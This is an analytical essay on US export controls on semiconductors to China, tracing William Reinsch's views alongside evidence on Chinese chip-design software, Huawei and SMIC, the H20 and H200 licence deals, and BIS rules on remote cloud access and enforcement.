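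The best measurement it cites comes from an April 2024 study by the New York Federal Reserve. After new export controls, the revenue of affected American suppliers fell by 8.6 percent, while non-American companies selling to the same Chinese buyers had higher revenue and profits. This supports the claim that controls reduce American companies' sales and shift some of them to competitors, but it does not show that research spending fell. ITIF (2025), from a Washington technology think tank, models a complete break with the Chinese market, far more than the controls have caused.

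Reinsch and his co-authors recommended that the Commerce Department survey American toolmakers to collect much of the missing data. They wanted fewer new unilateral controls and more incentives for allies to adopt matching ones. To win the allies' agreement, they suggested dropping some of the restrictions the allies disputed, such as those on tools for memory chips and for 14- and 16-nanometre chips, and enforcing the rest better. They did not oppose all controls on tools, and cited extreme ultraviolet lithography, which only ASML can supply, as a case where controls work. They conceded that relaxing the rules would probably not bring China back to American suppliers.

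### Design software

Three companies dominate the market for the software that engineers use to design chips: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, a US-based subsidiary of Germany's Siemens. Reinsch and Junusova published the series' report on this industry in October 2025, with additional funding from SEMI ESDA, an industry group for chip-design companies. They relied on market figures, earlier studies, and case studies of Huawei and Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier of this software.

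The three companies' share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 90 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, depending on the estimate. Chinese suppliers' share rose from 6.2 percent in 2018 to 11.5 percent in 2020 and 12.5 percent in 2022. Most of that growth came before August 2022, when Washington restricted software for the most advanced chip designs, though it overlapped with the American measures against ZTE and Huawei.

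Chip-design software is hard to replace because designing a chip takes more than 40 steps, and few companies can support them all. For advanced chips, the software must also match a manufacturer's production process, which changes about once a month. Huawei bought ten-year licences before the restrictions, but it can no longer get updates or technical support. Chinese suppliers spend about $270 million a year on research, compared with $4.6 billion for the global industry. Experts cited in the report thought China would need at least another decade to produce leading tools.

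Reinsch and Junusova concluded that designing out was a smaller threat to this part of the industry than America's shortage of engineers and its trouble enforcing the controls. They recommended training more workers, protecting intellectual property and improving enforcement. Their conclusion significantly qualifies the series' warnings about designing out. China can replace some American products much faster than others, so growth in etching machines is a poor guide to what will happen in software.

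### Huawei and SMIC

Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia in AI chips, in significant part because of US and allied controls. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still trailed one that Nvidia had released in 2022. A widening gap suggests that controls have not mainly strengthened Chinese companies.

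The gap in quantity is even larger. Feith cited estimates that in 2026 Huawei would make the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, and the United States about 6.9 million. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* attributes a significant setback in China's AI chipmaking to the restrictions on tools.

Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres are more worried about China's progress in *The Lithography Loophole*, published by the American Enterprise Institute in April 2026. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet ones to expose the most important layers of a chip two, three or four times. It was selling seven-nanometre chips made this way in 2022. The method is slow and wasteful. SMIC's five-nanometre process costs an estimated 40 to 50 percent more than that of TSMC, the Taiwanese market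 leader, and as few as 20 percent of the chips may work.

Fedasiuk and Torres nevertheless expect China's machines to be able to print the 1.6 million AI processor dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of the chips) that Huawei wants in 2026. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI chips in 2025, mostly using dies that TSMC had made before US sanctions stopped the supply. Fedasiuk and Torres want Washington to control machines according to what they can do, refuse licences for all of China by default, and press the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing machines already in China.

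The two accounts are compatible because Huawei can make many more chips each year and still fall further behind Nvidia, which is improving faster from a much higher base. AEI also puts China's current output at only 1 to 2 percent of the US-led industry's capacity. So far, this evidence fits Reinsch's 2022 prediction that the controls would succeed in the short run.

It does not support the idea that lost Chinese sales would slow research at Nvidia, whose lead has grown. Reinsch had already written in his column that the effect on chipmakers' revenue was small and the effect on toolmakers larger, so toolmakers are the better test of whether lost sales slow research.

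SMIC's near-frontier chips also depend on Dutch lithography machines, not Chinese replacements for them, so its success is a different problem from the one Reinsch emphasised. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's sales of the relevant type of machine in 2024. This reliance on Dutch equipment bears out his view that controls need allied support, but it is also an argument for tightening them, as Fedasiuk and Torres conclude.

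### Whether China would have built substitutes anyway

Feith replies that China did not need American controls to make it self-sufficient. It faced no comparable restrictions on solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles or high-speed rail, yet it came to dominate those industries or learned to supply itself. On this view, selling China more advanced chips would help its industry without making the country any less determined to become self-sufficient. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which draws on Chinese policy documents and company data, also dates China's effort to make its own chip tools to before the American controls.

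Reinsch agrees that China's decision came first, but he wrote in his column that the controls had "no doubt accelerated" its efforts. The packaging report explains how the controls could have done this. Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency for years, but Chinese chipmakers kept buying American machines because they were better. The measures against ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 made buying them look risky, and the October 2022 rules then gave the whole industry a commercial reason to pursue the self-sufficiency Beijing wanted. An employee of an American chip company told Whitney and colleagues that the rules had poured "jet fuel" on Chinese innovation.

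The equipment figures fit this account but do not prove it. The Chinese share of tools nearly doubled in the year after the rules, but an earlier estimate, in a 2021 Georgetown University report, was only 8 percent. If the estimates are comparable, the share had already more than doubled before the rules could have had much effect. Government subsidies were also growing, and nobody can observe what Chinese plants would have bought without controls.

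Controls probably made Chinese companies work harder to develop substitutes but also made it more difficult for them to succeed. A chipmaker that cannot buy the best American machine has more reason to support a Chinese supplier, but it has fewer good machines to learn from and produces fewer working chips in the meantime. Reinsch's evidence is strongest on Chinese companies' effort, and Feith's is strongest on their results. Whether the effort eventually succeeds will vary by product, and extreme ultraviolet lithography is likely to take much longer than etching.

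### What Reinsch would add to controls

A delay is worth more if the United States uses the time to get further ahead. Wessner argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (CSIS, September 2026) that controls can slow China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and should be paired with sustained investment in innovation at home. Reinsch made a similar case five years earlier in CSIS's *Properly Protecting U.S. Security*, where he told senators that they would do better to pass the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip production and research, than to add export controls to the annual defence bill. He warned that making the foreign direct product rule a standard policy would drive research out of the United States as foreign companies tried to escape it. He also wrote that controls could not replace "a sound technology policy" that helps American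 industries grow. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022.

He also opposed restricting outbound American investment in foreign technology companies. After Jake Sullivan raised the idea in 2021, Reinsch wrote in his CSIS column that the administration seemed "about to make a major mistake," though he did not give his reasons there.

In the same column, Reinsch called federal money for the chip industry a good idea but said it would not fully make up for the damage that overly restrictive controls would do. The interviews for the equipment report suggest one reason, which is that a grant can pay for research that lost sales would have funded but does not reassure a Chinese customer who expects Washington to block the sale of the next machine.

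## Chip sales as bargaining and the gaps in enforcement, 2025–2026

Chinese buyers already worried that Washington might block their next purchase. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked a purchase, allowed it again three months later, and then made the sellers pay for permission.

Nvidia had designed the H20, an AI processor, to stay below the American limits, as it had the A800 before it. In April 2025 Nvidia revealed that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and it shipped none to Chinese customers in the following quarter, Fortune (2025) reported. On 14 July the company said that it would soon receive licences, and its rival AMD expected the same for its MI308 chip. Officials had ruled out such sales several times, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025). In August the two companies agreed to give the US government 15 percent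 of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for the licences (Lowenkron and Sasso, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, 2025).

The administration had more than one reason for changing course. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thought the United States could still "addict" China to American technology. Rhodium Group, a research firm, notes that officials also presented the reversal as leverage in negotiations with Beijing and had been open to Nvidia's lobbying. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed extending the revenue-share model.

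### Reinsch on the licences and the payment

In CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, Reinsch treated the sale and the payment as separate matters and criticized the payment much more harshly. The chips did not surprise him, because a government that sets a limit gives manufacturers a reason to build something just below it. He had seen this happen in 1983, when the United States put tariffs on Japanese motorcycles with engines above 700 cubic centimetres, and within a few months manufacturers were marketing motorcycles with engines of 695 cubic centimetres.

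He then described a disagreement about where to draw the line. Opponents of the sales thought the limits were too loose and let through chips that compromised American security. Supporters answered that the chips complied with the limits, that the revenue would pay for the next generation, and that the United States should "flood the zone" by spreading its AI technology so widely that it becomes the world standard. Reinsch suspected that both sides were wrong about China, since neither refusing to sell nor selling freely would change its plans.

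Even if that is true, it does not settle whether to sell, because a refusal that leaves China's plans unchanged can still delay them. In 2020 Reinsch himself named delay and higher costs as the realistic aims of export controls. In the column, he does not consider how long a ban on the H20 would have delayed China.

Reinsch knew of no precedent for charging an export fee, and he saw two legal obstacles to the payment. The Constitution bans taxes on exports from the states. The government could reply that many of the chips ship from factories in Taiwan, or that the charge falls on revenue rather than the volume of goods, though he doubted that courts would accept the revenue argument. The Export Control Reform Act also explicitly prohibits charging a fee for an export licence. But it was unclear who could sue, apart from the two companies that had already agreed to pay.

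He considered the ethical problem more serious. He wrote that the deal signalled that "U.S. national security is up for sale" and that regulators now worked on a "pay to play" basis. If large companies can buy the rules they want, he argued, the result will be corruption and bad policy. He also thought the arrangement created great uncertainty, because the government had not carefully stated which exports were dangerous.

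The payment also weakens the commercial case for the sales, because a 15 percent share takes $150 million out of every $1 billion in revenue before the company can spend any of it on research. The payment doesn't change what a chip can do once it reaches China. The government charged two companies the same percentage for different chips, which suggests that it was not pricing the risk. That weakens the argument it could make that some sales carry a modest risk and the public should get something for accepting it.

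### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-most advanced AI chip, and that the government would collect 25 percent of the sales, according to The Express Tribune's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Under a January 2026 BIS rule, the bureau now reviews licence applications for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip case by case. CNAS (2026) estimated that China could acquire computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s from the two companies' chips. The total could reach 2.3 million if the administration approved every type of chip the rule newly allowed.

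Rhodium Group had described the H20 reversal as a move from fixed controls to a sliding scale. The H200 decision went further in that direction, and in this respect it resembles the policy Reinsch ran in the 1990s. Before the H200 decision, he had called revising the fixed limits "worth considering" in his CSIS column *Sorting Out the United States–China Relationship*. He complained, among other things, that the limits had made companies' compliance checks far more complicated.

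The methods differ, however. In the 1990s BIS raised a published threshold, which any exporter could read to know where it stood. The government did not negotiate those increases with individual companies or collect a share of the sales. A case-by-case licence leaves more to officials' discretion, which lets them look closely at each buyer but makes the outcome harder for a company to predict.

Reinsch did not believe that sales could make China dependent again. He wrote that Lutnick's plan underestimated China's progress in developing its own technology and that "that ship has sailed." China's response to the H200 gives him some support. According to CSIS, Beijing put its own limits on imports of the chip, which suggests that it does not want its industry to depend on foreign chips. But the limits also imply that Chinese companies still want the chips, since Beijing would otherwise have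 no need to restrict them. Reinsch had written that the day when China neither wanted nor needed American technology "may already have arrived," but for Chinese AI companies it apparently had not.

### Export controls in the trade talks

H20 sales were part of a larger exchange. During the trade conflict of spring 2025, the United States restricted exports of chip-design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics. It also suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. In June the two governments agreed that China would issue licences for rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts, and that the United States would lift its new controls and allow licensed H20 sales. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that neither side should have used export controls in this way, and finds no clear security reason for restricting ethane.

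Reinsch called American policy towards China that summer "incoherent". Officials who saw China as an existential threat wanted to hold it back by any means, while Trump believed that he and Xi Jinping could work out a deal if they sat down together. The administration imposed and lifted export controls abruptly, and Reinsch found that the changes tracked progress in the trade talks. He summed up the latest round of talks as a trade of magnets for students and minerals for export controls.

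Reinsch attributed this to China's leverage as well as Trump's style. China supplied materials that American factories and the armed forces needed, and it had shown that it would withhold them. He thought this leverage explained the concession on the H20. He proposed building up supplies at home and, since that would take years, working with trusted partner countries in the meantime instead of insisting that all production return to the United States.

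Reinsch also thought a comprehensive deal was impossible because each side's main demands were unacceptable to the other. He expected more sudden policy changes, followed by a minor agreement, probably over Chinese purchases, that Trump would present as a major victory.

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List to foreign companies at least half owned by a listed company. Until then, a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On 9 October China announced wider controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, and each side suspended its new measure. The American suspension was to last until 9 November 2026, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. China also promised to buy American farm goods.

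Reinsch was right about the size of the deal but underestimated how much Washington would concede on technology. He had listed looser technology controls among the Chinese demands that the United States could not accept. The United States did not accept that demand in full, but it suspended the affiliates rule within about six weeks of introducing it, and the H200 announcement came a month later.

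The exchange is easier to defend than the 15 percent payment. The administration gave up a security measure to protect the supply of rare earths, which matter to American defence production, and it suspended the affiliates rule for only a year. But the suspension reopened the enforcement gap that the rule was meant to close, and it gave China a reason to expect that threatening mineral supplies could remove other American rules too.

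By 2026 Reinsch saw the same weakness in the wider relationship. CSIS's *A Summit of Equals*, his column on that year's first Trump–Xi summit, covers trade, Taiwan and Iran but not chip controls. He noted that the usual American complaints about subsidies, overcapacity and intellectual property theft apparently had not come up. He took this as an implicit admission that the United States had limited leverage to change China. He thought accepting a relationship of equals was realistic, though Trump would never say so.

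### What the bureau is for

Reinsch had set out his view of BIS's job in *BIS Redux*, a 2021 CSIS column prompted by an argument over who should run the bureau. One camp wanted a China hardliner because it believed the industries BIS regulates had captured the bureau. Reinsch had heard this claim for 35 years. The same suspicion had led senators to separate the bureau from the Commerce Department's export promotion staff in the 1980s. Reinsch thought the separation missed the point, although it had created the job he later held.

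Reinsch answered the charge of capture by saying that Commerce shares virtually all licensing decisions with Defense and State. A department that loses can appeal as far as the president, so Commerce cannot override the others on its own. He also argued that BIS needs a close relationship with industry because officials have to know which products are coming and how a proposed control would affect the companies that make them. He wanted leaders who could write clear rules. He wrote that the White House would make the important decisions on China and that Commerce needed people who could carry them out efficiently.

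This defence works better for individual licences than for policy. Three departments can check each other on whether a particular buyer is safe, but the process offers little protection when the president decides to trade a control for a purchase agreement. And a bureau that relies on companies to explain their technology will hear a lot about the cost of controls, because those companies want to sell.

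BIS has since moved away from the model he described. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reports that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, and proposes four steps to keep the burden on exporters manageable. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text of BIS's most important rule of 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

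The AI Diffusion Rule is an example of unclear regulation. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to control the spread of advanced chips worldwide, and it included some limits on cloud access. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, which it had never enforced. But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, so exporters had to work from a rulebook that included provisions the government had disowned. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance affecting chip exports to data centres around the world. Morgan Lewis' *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to Global Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's post about a compliance podcast, refers in its title to possible "AI Diffusion Confusion". The post also mentions a bill in Congress that would quadruple the maximum fines. Higher fines would make mistakes more expensive without clarifying the rules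 for exporters trying to comply.

### Renting chips abroad

Remote access was a known problem long before the 2026 rule. Reinsch and Margot Putnam, a CSIS intern, wrote about it in CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* while the October 2022 rules were still new. Their main example was iFlytek, a partly state-owned Chinese voice-recognition company on the Entity List for its role in the surveillance of Uyghurs. The company could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips, but it could rent time on them through other companies. A developer that rents for long enough can train AI models much as if it owned the chips.

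They considered four responses:

- The government could wait and see whether the problem grew.
- It could require cloud providers to get a licence to serve all customers, all Chinese customers or selected Chinese customers.
- It could ban Chinese access to cloud services within US jurisdiction that ran on restricted chips.
- It could require a licence for certain uses, such as facial recognition.

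Reinsch and Putnam thought licensing by customer was the most practical option because BIS already had the machinery for it. They recognised that lists have a weakness, since companies change their names and officials have to catch up. Licensing by use looked narrower but depended on customers being truthful about their activities and on cloud providers judging their answers. They expected further gaps whichever option the government chose.

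Whether this is a loophole is disputed. According to Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*, BIS stated in 2009 that using a computer remotely did not count as an export. The law lets the bureau regulate the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents computing time receives none of the hardware. On this view, Chinese companies were following a settled policy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) agrees that the rentals were legal, even in data centres inside the United States. It also reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese bodies had sought restricted technology through cloud services in other countries. A bill to close the gap passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

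The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule filed on 16 November, avoids much of the legal difficulty by regulating chip exports instead of the rental of computing power. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that remotely supplies, or plans to supply, significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the restriction also applies when a customer's ultimate parent company is based in one of those countries.

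This rule is close to the broader form of the option Reinsch and Putnam preferred. It depends on where a company and its parent are based, so a buyer can't escape it just by changing its name. The rule also includes a small element of licensing by use, because it exempts the commercial recommendation systems that shops and social media companies run.

BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Diversion is difficult to measure from sales figures because an invoice address is weak evidence of where a chip ends up. Nvidia's revenue from customers invoiced in Singapore rose 80 percent in a year to $10.1 billion in the quarter it reported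 in August 2025, but Nvidia told investors that the products almost always went elsewhere, and that American customers accounted for 99 percent of its controlled data-centre revenue billed to Singapore.

The new rule leaves much of that tracing to exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories, which must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Reinsch's 2021 argument for close ties with industry is especially strong here, since the government needs companies to understand the rule and report what they find. The government is also asking them to look for reasons to turn away paying customers, which worries people who fear regulatory capture.

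In his 2025 CSIS column, Reinsch supported selling American chips widely outside China, and cited the agreements to supply AI chips to the United Arab Emirates as part of that strategy. He warned that the main risk was "leakage" from third countries to China, and that Washington would have to choose very carefully whom to trust. The November rule is meant to make the strategy safer, but each added licence also makes American chips less convenient for the countries Washington wants to win over.

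Reinsch returned to the subject within days. *The Trade Guys* released its episode on remote access on 23 November 2026, and CSIS published his column *Loopholes Are for Exporters, Not Just Taxpayers* the next day.

### How much enforcement can achieve

Chris McGuire is more optimistic about controls. He spent a decade as a civil servant at the State Department and worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he sees signs that the chip controls are working and argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. He also thinks AI chips differ from the other products China has learned to make for itself.

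If McGuire is right that China cannot make enough good chips, gaps in enforcement are serious, because China gains a great deal from each chip it buys, smuggles or rents. The same reasoning counts against the H200 licences, which legally supply what enforcement officers are trying to keep out. Reinsch's doubts about China's long-term dependence do not refute this, because even a shortage of a few years could matter while AI is advancing quickly.

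Reinsch doubts how far enforcement can go. In his 2026 column on Anthropic for CSIS, he wrote that "there is never a permanent, foolproof fix" and that controlling too much, controlling too little and relying on technical patches all fail. He admitted that this conclusion was depressing and that none of the three was clearly better, and he fell back on faster US innovation. The year before, he had acknowledged that deep cuts to the federal research budget would make innovating faster harder too.
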